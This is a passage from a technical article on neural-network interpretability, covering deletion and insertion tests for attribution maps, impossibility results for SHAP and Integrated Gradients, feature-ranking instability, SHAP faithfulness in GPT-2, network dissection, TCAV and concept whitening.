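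The two-input network gives its inputs identical weights, so at (1, 1) the order in which they are deleted or inserted makes no difference. The scores (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) therefore do equally well on both tests, even though (1, 0) would mislead anyone who read it as a description of the network.

The deletion and insertion tests can also disagree. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, ran both on 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. On the image network VGG16, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion area of any method (0.039, against 0.102 for Grad-CAM) but the worst insertion area (0.098, against 0.453 for Grad-CAM). This is probably because its highest scores fall on scattered pixels. Removing these pixels soon spoils a picture, but they don't make a recognisable picture by themselves.

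The replacement for a deleted patch matters as well. Poolpol and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that reads a picture as a sequence of patches, to sort breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They had 1,022 scans and kept 116 for testing. They compared several attribution methods by deleting patches in steps of 5%, and replaced the patches in four ways. Three of these painted over the patch with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch at all. These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better:

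| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers, as attention rollout does, but also uses gradients. When patches were blacked out, the best maps barely beat a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. When patches were masked in the attention instead, the same maps were clearly better than random. The value used for black was far outside the range of intensities in the scans, so a black patch probably disrupted the network wherever it was.

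In Poolpol and colleagues' tests, how far the methods beat chance depended on the replacement. Someone who had tried only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was much use. The results give less support to the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods also depends strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places under all four replacements, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the changes of order between them may be noise.

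Part of Grad-CAM's lead came from scoring the evidence for one class, whereas attention weights are not tied to a class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than plain attention rollout's 0.413.

The study used one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking may not carry over to a better one. The study does illustrate how little a map's appearance reveals. In its example of a malignant scan, Grad-CAM highlighted the lesion more diffusely than the other class-specific methods did, yet it matched or beat all of them on the full deletion and insertion tests.

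### The right output by another route

Deletion and insertion tests record only the network's output. Zhang and McMillan showed what this can miss by optimising maps solely for a high insertion score. At each of five levels of removal, their optimiser selects the pixels to keep so as to raise the class score as far as it can, and it then averages the five results into one map. The optimised maps had insertion areas of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, another image network, compared with 0.453 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM. But the maps consisted of scattered fragments, and the same optimisation could produce the requested class from an all-black picture for 94.7% of targets on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50.

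Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the network was reaching its answer in the usual way. They took the original photograph and switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss hurt most, until the probability of the class fell below half its starting value. These were the channels that supported the original answer. They repeated the insertion test with the same channels switched off, and calculated

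ρ = (insertion area with those channels off) / (insertion area with all channels on)

For eight existing methods, ρ was between 0.36 and 0.46, so switching off the channels removed more than half of the insertion score. For the optimised maps, ρ was 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels barely lowered the score for any method. The optimised maps therefore produced the right output largely through other channels, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

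The large effect appeared with a map optimised for the test, so it isn't evidence that ordinary maps reroute the computation to the same degree. It is a reason to be careful with any method tuned on insertion scores. Zhang and McMillan also built a constrained version of their optimiser, which blocks changes that would push activations further from their values on the original photograph. With this constraint, ρ fell to 0.36 and 0.42, and the optimiser produced the requested class from a black picture for only 0.1% of targets. Its insertion areas, 0.512 and 0.590, were still higher than Grad-CAM's.

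The measure also has weaknesses. Setting channels to zero can put a network into a state that no real picture would produce. On a vision transformer, where the researchers switched off patches instead of channels, the unconstrained optimiser had a ratio of 0.453, slightly better than the 0.467 of AttnLRP, an established method. The black-picture test still exposed the optimiser, with a success rate of 99.5%.

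A small change to an input can also greatly alter its attribution map while the predicted class stays the same.

### What a score allows someone to infer

People often use an attribution map to predict what the network would do with a slightly different input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that scores from complete and linear methods, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, do not justify such predictions without further knowledge of the model. For example, a positive score for income in a loan decision does not by itself show that a higher income would raise the output.

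A model with one feature is enough to see why. Take the input x = 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Here are three models, each made of one or two straight lines:

| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −4 |

Models A and B have the same score, but near x = 1 the output of A rises with x and the output of B falls. Models A and C behave identically between 0.9 and 1.1 but have scores of opposite sign. The score depends on what the model does at the baseline, but the user is asking about its behavior near the input. The same construction works with many features because the functions in the table can be terms in a larger model. If a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, linearity in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense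 requires each feature to get the score of its own function.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to include models that combine the behaviour in question near the input with a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

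"No better than random guessing" has an exact meaning here. The user has two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and a rule for choosing between them on the basis of the scores. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

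specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gets 0.5 for each, and always answering "falls" gets 0 and 1. In the example, suppose a rule answers "rises" with probability p when the score is 1. It is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, which add up to 1 for any p.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome. The other is finding spurious features, such as a watermark in an X-ray that affects a network's diagnosis. They also consider the simpler question of whether the output responds to very small changes in a feature. The plain gradient is enough to answer this question perfectly if the changes are small enough, but complete and linear methods can still fail because they depend on a distant baseline.

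They criticise a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem doesn't cover a criterion that is either applied or not, because it needs a feature with more than a few possible values, but the inference is still unsafe. For example, suppose a function is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), each input adds 1 if it is switched on first and subtracts 1 if it is switched on second. The Shapley value averages these, so it is 0 for both inputs, even though switching off either one alone changes the output from 0 to 1.

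A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem occurs. Bilodeau and colleagues give one average result, for the simple family of curves a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. For the input 1 and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the true direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They determined the right answers by taking 20 test examples and moving one feature at a time through 20 values within 10% of its range on either side. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random on images.

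The image test was stricter than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel. People usually read a map by region, and a method that is useless for single pixels could still pick out the right region. The results for tables are harder to dismiss, because each feature is something like a person's income, and users would read its score directly.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe the theorem as holding when the assumptions are too general. This is fair, because the theorem covers every function a network could represent, and training may produce only a small, well-behaved subset of them. For example, if the user knows that the model is linear, the sign of the score and the position of the baseline reveal the direction of the feature's effect. Bilodeau and colleagues accept this. The disagreement is about whether ordinary trained networks are regular enough for the scores to work, and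 the experiments count against SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Anyone who relies on the scores for recourse needs a reason to think that their network is an exception.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose keeping linearity and dropping completeness. In the simplest version of their method, the score of x1 is the average output when x1 keeps its value and the other input ranges from 0 to 1. This gives each input of the two-input network a score of 1 at (1, 1). The theorem technically doesn't apply to this method, but the method doesn't solve the user's problem. With a single feature, the score is just f(x), so models A and B would again have the same score.

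Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to run the model on the inputs in question. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can try n random values of it and see whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount ε. This never reports an effect that isn't there. If the feature ranges over a distance δ, and the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, the chance of catching a real effect is at least

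1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

When 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 44 runs give a 99% chance. The number of runs needed rises exponentially when features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking a 10-pixel watermark with a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. This is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of computation for a large one. For the two-input network, four runs on inputs of 0 and 1 show that either input is enough, which no pair of scores can express.

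### Rankings across several networks

A different impossibility claim appears in *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*. It concerns global rankings, which put features in order of their importance to a model over a whole dataset, for example by their average absolute SHAP values. The paper asks for three properties:

- The ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever that model gives j the higher importance score.
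- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model under consideration.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

The remaining premise, the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, the first scores higher in one model and the second scores higher in another. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models.

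The stability condition therefore concerns several trained models rather than one fixed network. The formal definition doesn't require the models to be equally accurate, though the interesting cases are when they are. Suppose two features have the same distribution and predict the answer equally well. If one network computes 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2, another that computes 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 will be just as accurate on average but will reverse the ranking of the features, and each ranking is correct for its own network.

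The theorem changes nothing for someone reading a single network. Sorting the features by that network's scores gives a faithful ranking, and a complete one if no scores are equal. The theorem rules out treating one network's ranking as a fact about the data, or about every network trained on the data. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model relies on both income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining with a different random seed could change which of the two ranks first, and with it the main reason given to a rejected applicant. That would trouble the lender, but the explanation could still be true of the model that made the decision.

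"Faithful" also has a weak meaning in this theorem, which requires only that the ranking match the importance scores. The proof takes those scores as given, so it would still hold if they described each network's computation poorly.

Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which they say brings the rate of reversals below 1% and leaves interchangeable features tied. Their predictions about the size of the problem are less reliable. For boosted decision trees with two features correlated at 0.9, their basic formula predicts that the tree-builder will use one feature 5.26 times as often as the other, but the measured ratios ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. They offer no comparable formula for neural networks.

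The paper is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers. It names no journal or conference, so its findings should be treated as unreviewed. A proof-checking program has verified its theorems, which is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the premises, but the program can't check whether the premises describe real models. The paper also wrongly says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when Integrated Gradients has both. None of this affects the central argument, which is short enough to check by hand.

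### Testing scores inside a language model

Attribution methods can also score features inside a network, where researchers can change a feature directly and compare the effect with its score. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a long list of features (here 32,768), few of which are active at once.

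They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, and computed SHAP scores for the probes. They then steered the language model by increasing one feature at a time, and recorded how much this changed the likelihood of the model producing "wonderful" relative to "awful". The main comparison covered 116 features that were active reasonably often.

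For the probe with a hidden layer, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but much less with the steering results. The size of a feature's SHAP score had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of its effect. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.16, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right, and one might expect them to agree because they use similar formulas. For the simpler linear probe, the raw weights predicted the direction of the effect better than SHAP did, with a correlation of 0.41 against −0.05.

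This comparison is flawed because the SHAP scores explain the probe, while steering tests the language model. A probe can rely on a feature that the language model hardly uses when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful", so the correlation could be low even if SHAP explains the probe correctly. The experiment is better evidence against the common shortcut of explaining a probe and treating the result as an explanation of the underlying model.

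Averaging scores over many sentences made them worse at predicting the direction of effects. Among features that were active in a given sentence, SHAP scores for that sentence had an average correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effects for the linear probe. The correlation for the averaged scores was −0.31. Scores for individual sentences also seemed much better than averaged scores at predicting the size of effects, but that advantage disappeared when Xie and Al-Moubayed left out inactive features. Switching off a feature that is already off does nothing, so including inactive features inflates the measured accuracy of a method that gives them low scores.

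Their last test used pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. They either added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the one word that carried a sentence's sentiment. They then checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activations had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores reached 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions.

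## How concept whitening ties a node to a concept

Attribution scores don't show what a hidden node represents. One way to find out is to run pictures of many known things through the network and look for nodes that respond to only one of them. Such nodes exist, but much of the information about their concepts is in other nodes. Concept whitening is meant to solve this problem.

### Nodes that match a concept

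Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for image networks. They assembled a dataset of pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They then stretched the channel's grid to the size of the picture, marked the region above the threshold, and compared it with the region that people had labelled:

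IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and the pixel counts cover the whole dataset. If a channel marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 200, and 30 are in both, the IoU is 30/270, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8% of their pixels.

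*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) applied the method to a VGG16 network trained to recognise scenes. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, although the training data had no object labels.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether any mixture of channels would match concepts as well as single channels do. They rotated the latent space of a layer with 256 channels, which replaces each channel with a weighted mixture of all of them. The layers above can reverse the rotation exactly, so the network can still produce the same outputs. After a random rotation, the number of concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the layers above a rotated layer and reached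 an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

Ordinary training therefore gives some channels a meaning that people can name, but the network's accuracy doesn't depend on the channels having those meanings. Concept whitening relies on this. If a rotation that scrambles the channels barely lowers accuracy, one that makes them easier to read may barely lower it too.

A channel that matches a concept doesn't fully account for how the network represents it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that few channels pass the 0.04 threshold, even in the network with the most matches, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel. It also says that a match doesn't show whether removing the channel would affect how the network handles the concept.

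*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) measured how much information about a concept a single channel misses. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi trained a weighted combination of all the channels in a layer and compared it with the best single channel. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the combination did at least as well at detecting whether a concept was in a picture for 88% of concepts, and at marking the concept's pixels for 76%. Some advantage is expected because a combination has more freedom than a single channel, but for certain colours it did up to four times as well. Detection accuracy stopped improving at about 50 channels for most types of concept.

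Fong and Vedaldi also found channels that several concepts shared, such as one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Some sharing is unavoidable when a layer has fewer channels than there are concepts.

### Directions instead of nodes

A weighted combination of nodes corresponds to a direction in latent space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method based on such directions called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To get a vector for "striped", the user runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and points towards the striped side.

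The method then asks how the score of a class, such as "zebra", would change after a tiny step along v:

S(x) = ∇h(z) · v

Here z is the list of activations for the picture x, and ∇h(z) is the gradient of the class score with respect to those activations. With a gradient of (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S, so if the rest of the network were linear, the gradient would be the same for every picture and the score would be 0 or 1, however weak the effect.

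Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In widely used image networks, "striped" mattered for zebras and "red" for fire engines, but "female" also mattered for aprons, which exposed a bias that nobody had put into the labels.

They also ran a test with a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures with captions written across them, varying how often the captions were correct, then removed the captions to check what each network relied on. TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to two of the networks, they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

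TCAV works on a trained network and with any concept a user can illustrate. Chen and colleagues object that it relies on the latent space being neatly arranged, which training does not ensure. For example, if all the activations lie far from the origin, every concept lies in nearly the same direction from it. Centring the activations solves this problem, but not the one caused by strongly correlated nodes.

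Consider a layer with two nodes whose centred activations have the covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Each node has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so the points form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal. Suppose pictures of airplanes have average activations of (1, 0.5) and pictures of beds have (0.5, 1). The cosine of the angle between these averages is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which makes the concepts look closely related. But the averages lie on opposite sides of the cloud's long axis, and the gap between them is substantial for such a narrow cloud.

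The objection applies fully to methods that point a vector at a concept's average. It applies less to TCAV, whose vectors come from a classifier. A classifier that accounts for the covariance would use the direction (2, −1) for airplanes and (−1, 2) for beds, so the average bed picture would score 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 on the airplane vector. However, the two vectors have a cosine of −0.8, so moving towards "airplane" also moves away from "bed", and the TCAV score for airplanes mixes the two effects.

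Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. Kim and colleagues knew this and used it to compare such concepts directly. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that concept vectors can also be inconsistent across layers and can depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

### Whitening, then rotating

Concept whitening builds perpendicular concept directions into the network. It replaces a batch normalisation layer, a standard component that rescales each node separately and leaves the nodes correlated. The new layer centres the activations, whitens them and rotates them:

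z′ = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

The vector μ holds each node's mean activation. W is a whitening matrix, meaning WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Q is an orthogonal matrix, so its columns q1, q2, … are perpendicular and have length 1. The jth new activation measures how far the whitened point lies along qj.

After multiplication by W, every node has a variance of 1 and no two nodes are correlated. The new covariance matrix is WΣWᵀ, and the condition on W makes this the identity matrix I. One method, PCA (principal component analysis) whitening, measures each point along the long and short axes of the cloud and divides each measurement by the standard deviation along that axis.

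In the example, the long axis runs along (1, 1) with a variance of 1.8, and the short axis runs along (1, −1) with a variance of 0.2. The airplane average lies 1.06 along the long axis and 0.35 along the short one. Dividing these by √1.8 and √0.2 gives (0.79, 0.79). The bed average becomes (0.79, −0.79), so the two concepts are exactly perpendicular.

| Stage | Airplane average | Bed average |
|---|---|---|
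| Centred | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| Whitened | (0.79, 0.79) | (0.79, −0.79) |
| Rotated by 45° | (0, 1.12) | (1.12, 0) |

Whitening has separated the concepts, but neither node represents just one of them yet. The first node responds equally to airplanes and beds, and the second is positive for airplanes and negative for beds. Rotating the points anticlockwise by 45° puts each concept on its own axis, so the first node becomes the bed node and the second becomes the airplane node.

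Whitened data have the same spread in every direction, so they stay white after the rotation. Their covariance matrix I becomes QᵀIQ = QᵀQ = I. The condition on W therefore can't determine a unique rotation, and in a layer of 512 nodes it leaves 130,816 independent angles undecided. The concept examples determine the angles that align nodes with concepts, so a node's meaning comes from the rotation.

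Leaving those angles undecided may result in fewer channels that match concepts. Bau and colleagues had already found markedly fewer in a network with batch normalisation, and they suspected that normalisation made it easier for training to rotate the axes.

Chen and colleagues use a different kind of whitening, called ZCA, which rotates the PCA result back towards the original axes. In this symmetrical example, ZCA would put both concepts on axes without Q, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the concept averages were (1, 1) and (1, −1), ZCA would move them to (0.75, 0.75) and (2.24, −2.24), and Q would still have to rotate them onto the axes.

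The two averages also come out perpendicular only by coincidence. Whitening removes correlations between nodes over the whole dataset, but it doesn't necessarily make the averages of any two concepts perpendicular. Suppose we replace beds with helicopters, which have an average of (1, 0.8). Whitening lowers the cosine between the airplane and helicopter averages only from 0.98 to 0.89. With the best rotation, airplane pictures have an average activation of 0.97 on the airplane node, but helicopter pictures still average 0.55 on it.

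### Training the rotation

The training procedure chooses Q to make each concept's examples as active as possible, on average, on that concept's own axis:

maximise Σj (average of qjᵀ W (z − μ) over the examples of concept j), with QᵀQ = I

Without the condition on Q, the procedure could raise the total indefinitely by making the vectors qj longer. In the whitened airplane and bed example, the total is 0.79 + 0.79 = 1.58 before the rotation and 2.24 after it. The formula doesn't directly penalise a node for responding to other concepts; only the perpendicular axes and the whitening discourage that.

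Training alternates between the network's main task and this alignment. With each batch of ordinary pictures, the procedure adjusts the layers before and after the module to reduce classification errors, keeping Q fixed, and updates running averages of μ and W. After every 20 batches it takes a batch of examples of each concept, keeps everything else fixed, and updates Q with a formula called the Cayley transform:

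Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

G is the gradient of the negated total above with respect to Q, and η is the step size, which a search procedure chooses at each update. Because transposing A reverses all its signs, the matrix in front of Q is a pure rotation and Q stays orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would stretch or skew the axes. In the example, a step size of 0.1 turns the axes by 9° and raises the total from 1.58 to 1.81. Chen and colleagues report no significant slowdown compared with batch normalisation, since the extra work happens only once every 20 batches.

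Concept examples directly change only Q. The earlier layers keep training on the main task and adapt to the new axes, but the concept examples don't train them to recognise airplanes. The procedure therefore aligns a node with whichever direction in the layer best fits the examples, and the fit can be poor if the layer computes nothing close to the concept.

The alignment also covers only the nodes assigned a concept. In a layer of 512 nodes with seven concepts, the other 505 nodes remain unlabelled.

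In an image network, a channel produces a grid of activations for each picture, but the alignment formula requires a single number. Chen and colleagues get this number by taking the largest activation in each small region of the grid and averaging these maxima. They also tried three other rules, and the choice of rule affects what a node appears to represent.

### Accuracy and similarity

Chen and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene categories of a dataset called Places365. For concepts, they used objects cropped from a separate collection of pictures, MS COCO, which has 80 labelled types of object. They took finished networks, replaced one batch normalisation layer with a concept whitening layer, and trained for one more pass over the data. These are the percentages of test pictures for which the network's first choice was correct, averaged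 over five runs with three random concepts each:

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

All the differences are below one percentage point. The small gains in the two larger networks may come from the extra training rather than from whitening. Accuracy also changed by less than half a point when the number of concepts rose from three to nine, though nine is still a small fraction of the nodes in a layer.

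To find out whether whitening separates concepts in a real network, Chen and colleagues took pictures of seven concepts and calculated the cosine between their activations in the 16th layer of ResNet18. They compared the average cosine between two concepts, d(p,q), with the averages within each concept:

ratio = d(p,q) / √( d(p,p) · d(q,q) )

A ratio of 1 means that pictures of two different concepts are as similar as pictures of the same concept. The average was 0.94 for the standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. The researchers kept batch normalisation in a third network and added a training objective for distinguishing the concepts in that layer. This network's ratio was still 0.85, so a layer can be trained to distinguish concepts without placing them in perpendicular directions.

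The ratio is a fairer measure of separation than the raw cosines, which look more impressive because whitening makes almost any two pictures look nearly unrelated. Chen and colleagues present the raw cosines between different concepts as evidence of separation. These averaged 0.05 with concept whitening and 0.74 in both other networks. But a cosine of 0.05 and a ratio of 0.35 imply that two pictures of the *same* concept had a cosine of only about 0.14 in the whitened layer, compared with about 0.79 in the standard one.

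Neither figure shows whether the rotation matched nodes to concepts, because rotating all the points together doesn't change the angles between them. A network could have the same ratio even if no node matched any concept.

### How pure the nodes are

Purity measures how well a node matches its concept. Chen and colleagues calculate it as the probability that a random picture of the concept activates the node more than a random picture of one of the other 79 concepts. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. In the 16th layer of ResNet18, the airplane node scored 0.993, the person node 0.966 and the bed node 0.906.

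Whitened nodes were generally purer than three alternatives taken from an ordinary network: TCAV vectors, vectors from a related method called IBD, and the best single channel for each concept. The comparison covered eight layers and 14 concepts, which were trained in two groups of seven.

The comparison may have been unfair to TCAV. Its classifiers learned to separate cropped objects from random scene photographs, but were tested on separating one kind of cropped object from 79 others. A vector that partly encoded "close-up of a single object" would do well in training and badly in the test. Concept whitening learned perpendicular axes for seven kinds of object together, which is closer to what the test measures. Its advantage over the best single channel is harder to attribute to an unfair comparison, because the researchers selected that channel by its test score.

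A pure node also may not hold everything the layer computes about its concept. Duke University's announcement of the work in Duke Today, *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’*, describes one neuron as controlling the information about each concept. The purity scores don't establish this, because each score comes from a single node and other nodes could carry the same information. Later researchers call this problem leakage.

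Some nodes had to represent objects that rarely appeared in the scene photographs. The pictures that most activated the "umbrella" node were of tents, and those for "bench" showed slats and wood grain. Such nodes could still have high purity scores because the purity test used cropped images of the objects. In an ordinary photograph, activation of the "umbrella" node may indicate a tent.

### Airplanes in the early layers

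Chen and colleagues also placed the module in earlier layers to see what a concept looks like before the network can recognise whole objects. In the second layer of ResNet18, the pictures that most activated the "airplane" node showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. The "bed" node responded to warm colours, and the "person" node to dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. The nodes were correspondingly less pure, with scores of 0.82 for airplanes, 0.69 for beds and 0.76 for people.

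The second layer computes little beyond colours and textures, so the rotation finds the mixture of these that best fits airplane pictures. The node's label is the concept the researcher chose, so the only way to learn what the node responds to is to look at the pictures that activate it.

The descriptions also depend on how the researchers turn a grid of activations into one number. If they use the largest activation in the whole grid, the early "bed" node seems to respond to boundaries between colours instead of warm colours. If they use a plain average, the early "person" node responds to dense texture.

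In one example, a picture of an orange sunset ranks high on "bed" and low on "airplane" in the second layer, and the order reverses in later layers, perhaps because airplanes often appear against skies. The researchers replaced one layer at a time, so each layer's ranking comes from a separately retrained network, although Duke Today describes the change as happening while the picture passes through the network. The comparison is still reasonable because all of these networks started from the same parameters and had only one more pass of training.

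### Whether the network uses a concept

A node can match a concept perfectly and have no influence on the answer. To measure its influence, Chen and colleagues shuffle the node's activations among the test pictures, so that each picture gets the value from another, and run the later layers on the result:

importance of node j = (loss after shuffling node j) / (original loss)

The loss measures the error. For example, if shuffling the airplane node raised the loss for the category "airfield" from 0.20 to 0.30, the node's importance for that category would be 1.5. A node that the network ignores has an importance of 1. In the experiments, "airplane" was important for recognising airfields and "book" for recognising libraries, while the importance of "airplane" for bedrooms was close to 1.

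Shuffling has an advantage over a TCAV score, which describes the effect of a tiny step, because it makes changes of a realistic size and keeps the node within its usual range of values. Whitening also helps keep the combinations of node values realistic. In the two-node example, the original nodes have a correlation of 0.8, so shuffling one would often pair a high value with a low one, which rarely happens in real data. Whitening removes this correlation, although the nodes can still depend on each other in more complicated ways.

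The importance score does not show whether a node was evidence for or against the category, because the loss can rise in either case. A user would need a further test to find out which. The score also measures the importance of whatever the node responds to, so for a node in the second layer it would measure the importance of pale objects on blue rather than airplanes.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on 9,058 images of skin lesions, which the network had to classify as malignant or not. They chose whether the patient was under 20 and whether the lesion was at least 10 mm across as the two concepts, because the dataset recorded both. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, was 72.3% with concept whitening and 71.7% without it. The age node had an importance of about 1, so the network barely used it. The size node was more important than roughly three quarters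 of the 512 nodes in its layer.

The most important node had no label. The researchers took the ten pictures that activated it most and used occlusion to find which regions the activation depended on. These regions lay along the lesion borders more consistently than the regions for the other nodes they inspected. Doctors consider an irregular border a major warning sign for melanoma, more important than size, so the result made medical sense.

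Duke Today reports that the network appeared to have formed a concept of "irregular border" on its own. The evidence for this is thin. Ten pictures can suggest that a node responds to borders, but they can't show that it distinguishes irregular borders from smooth ones, and the dataset had no labels to test this. Chen and colleagues more cautiously use the method to suggest what to label next. They propose that a physician label the borders so that a future network can have a node for them.

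### Concepts that occur together

Concept whitening gives a partial view of the network. Chen and colleagues present this as a deliberate tradeoff, since explaining every step would require more constraints and make the network less flexible.

Concept whitening requires all nodes to be uncorrelated, which is a poor fit for concepts that often appear together, such as airplanes and sky. Suppose the presence of an airplane and the presence of sky have a correlation of 0.6. If one node tracks airplanes perfectly, any node uncorrelated with it can have a correlation of at most 0.8 with sky. That second node would have to represent something like "more sky than the airplane would lead one to expect". If both nodes are allowed to be equally inexact, each can reach a correlation of 0.95 with its concept.

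Chen and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement that nodes be uncorrelated by sorting concepts into general topics. Nodes for different topics would stay uncorrelated, while nodes within a topic, such as those for airplanes and sky, could be correlated. The researcher would have to decide in advance which concepts belong together, and whitening would no longer separate the concepts that are most easily confused.

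## Whether a whitened node holds only its own concept

Duke University's announcement implied that the information about each concept runs through one node. If so, the airplane node would hold everything the layer computes about airplanes, no other node would show whether a picture contains one, and users could trust the nodes' names.

The whitened nodes that Chen and colleagues tested were uncorrelated and mostly pure, and the pictures that most activated them often looked right. But these results could occur even if every node in the layer carried information about several concepts. Suppose a node's activation is 3 for airplanes, 1 for beds and 0 for people. Its purity for airplanes is a perfect 1, and its top ten pictures all show airplanes, but its activation also distinguishes beds from people.

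### Uncorrelated nodes can share information

Zero correlation is weaker than it sounds. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². The mean of X is 0, the mean of Y is 2/3, and the mean of X·Y is 0, so

covariance = mean(XY) − mean(X)·mean(Y) = 0 − 0 · 2/3 = 0

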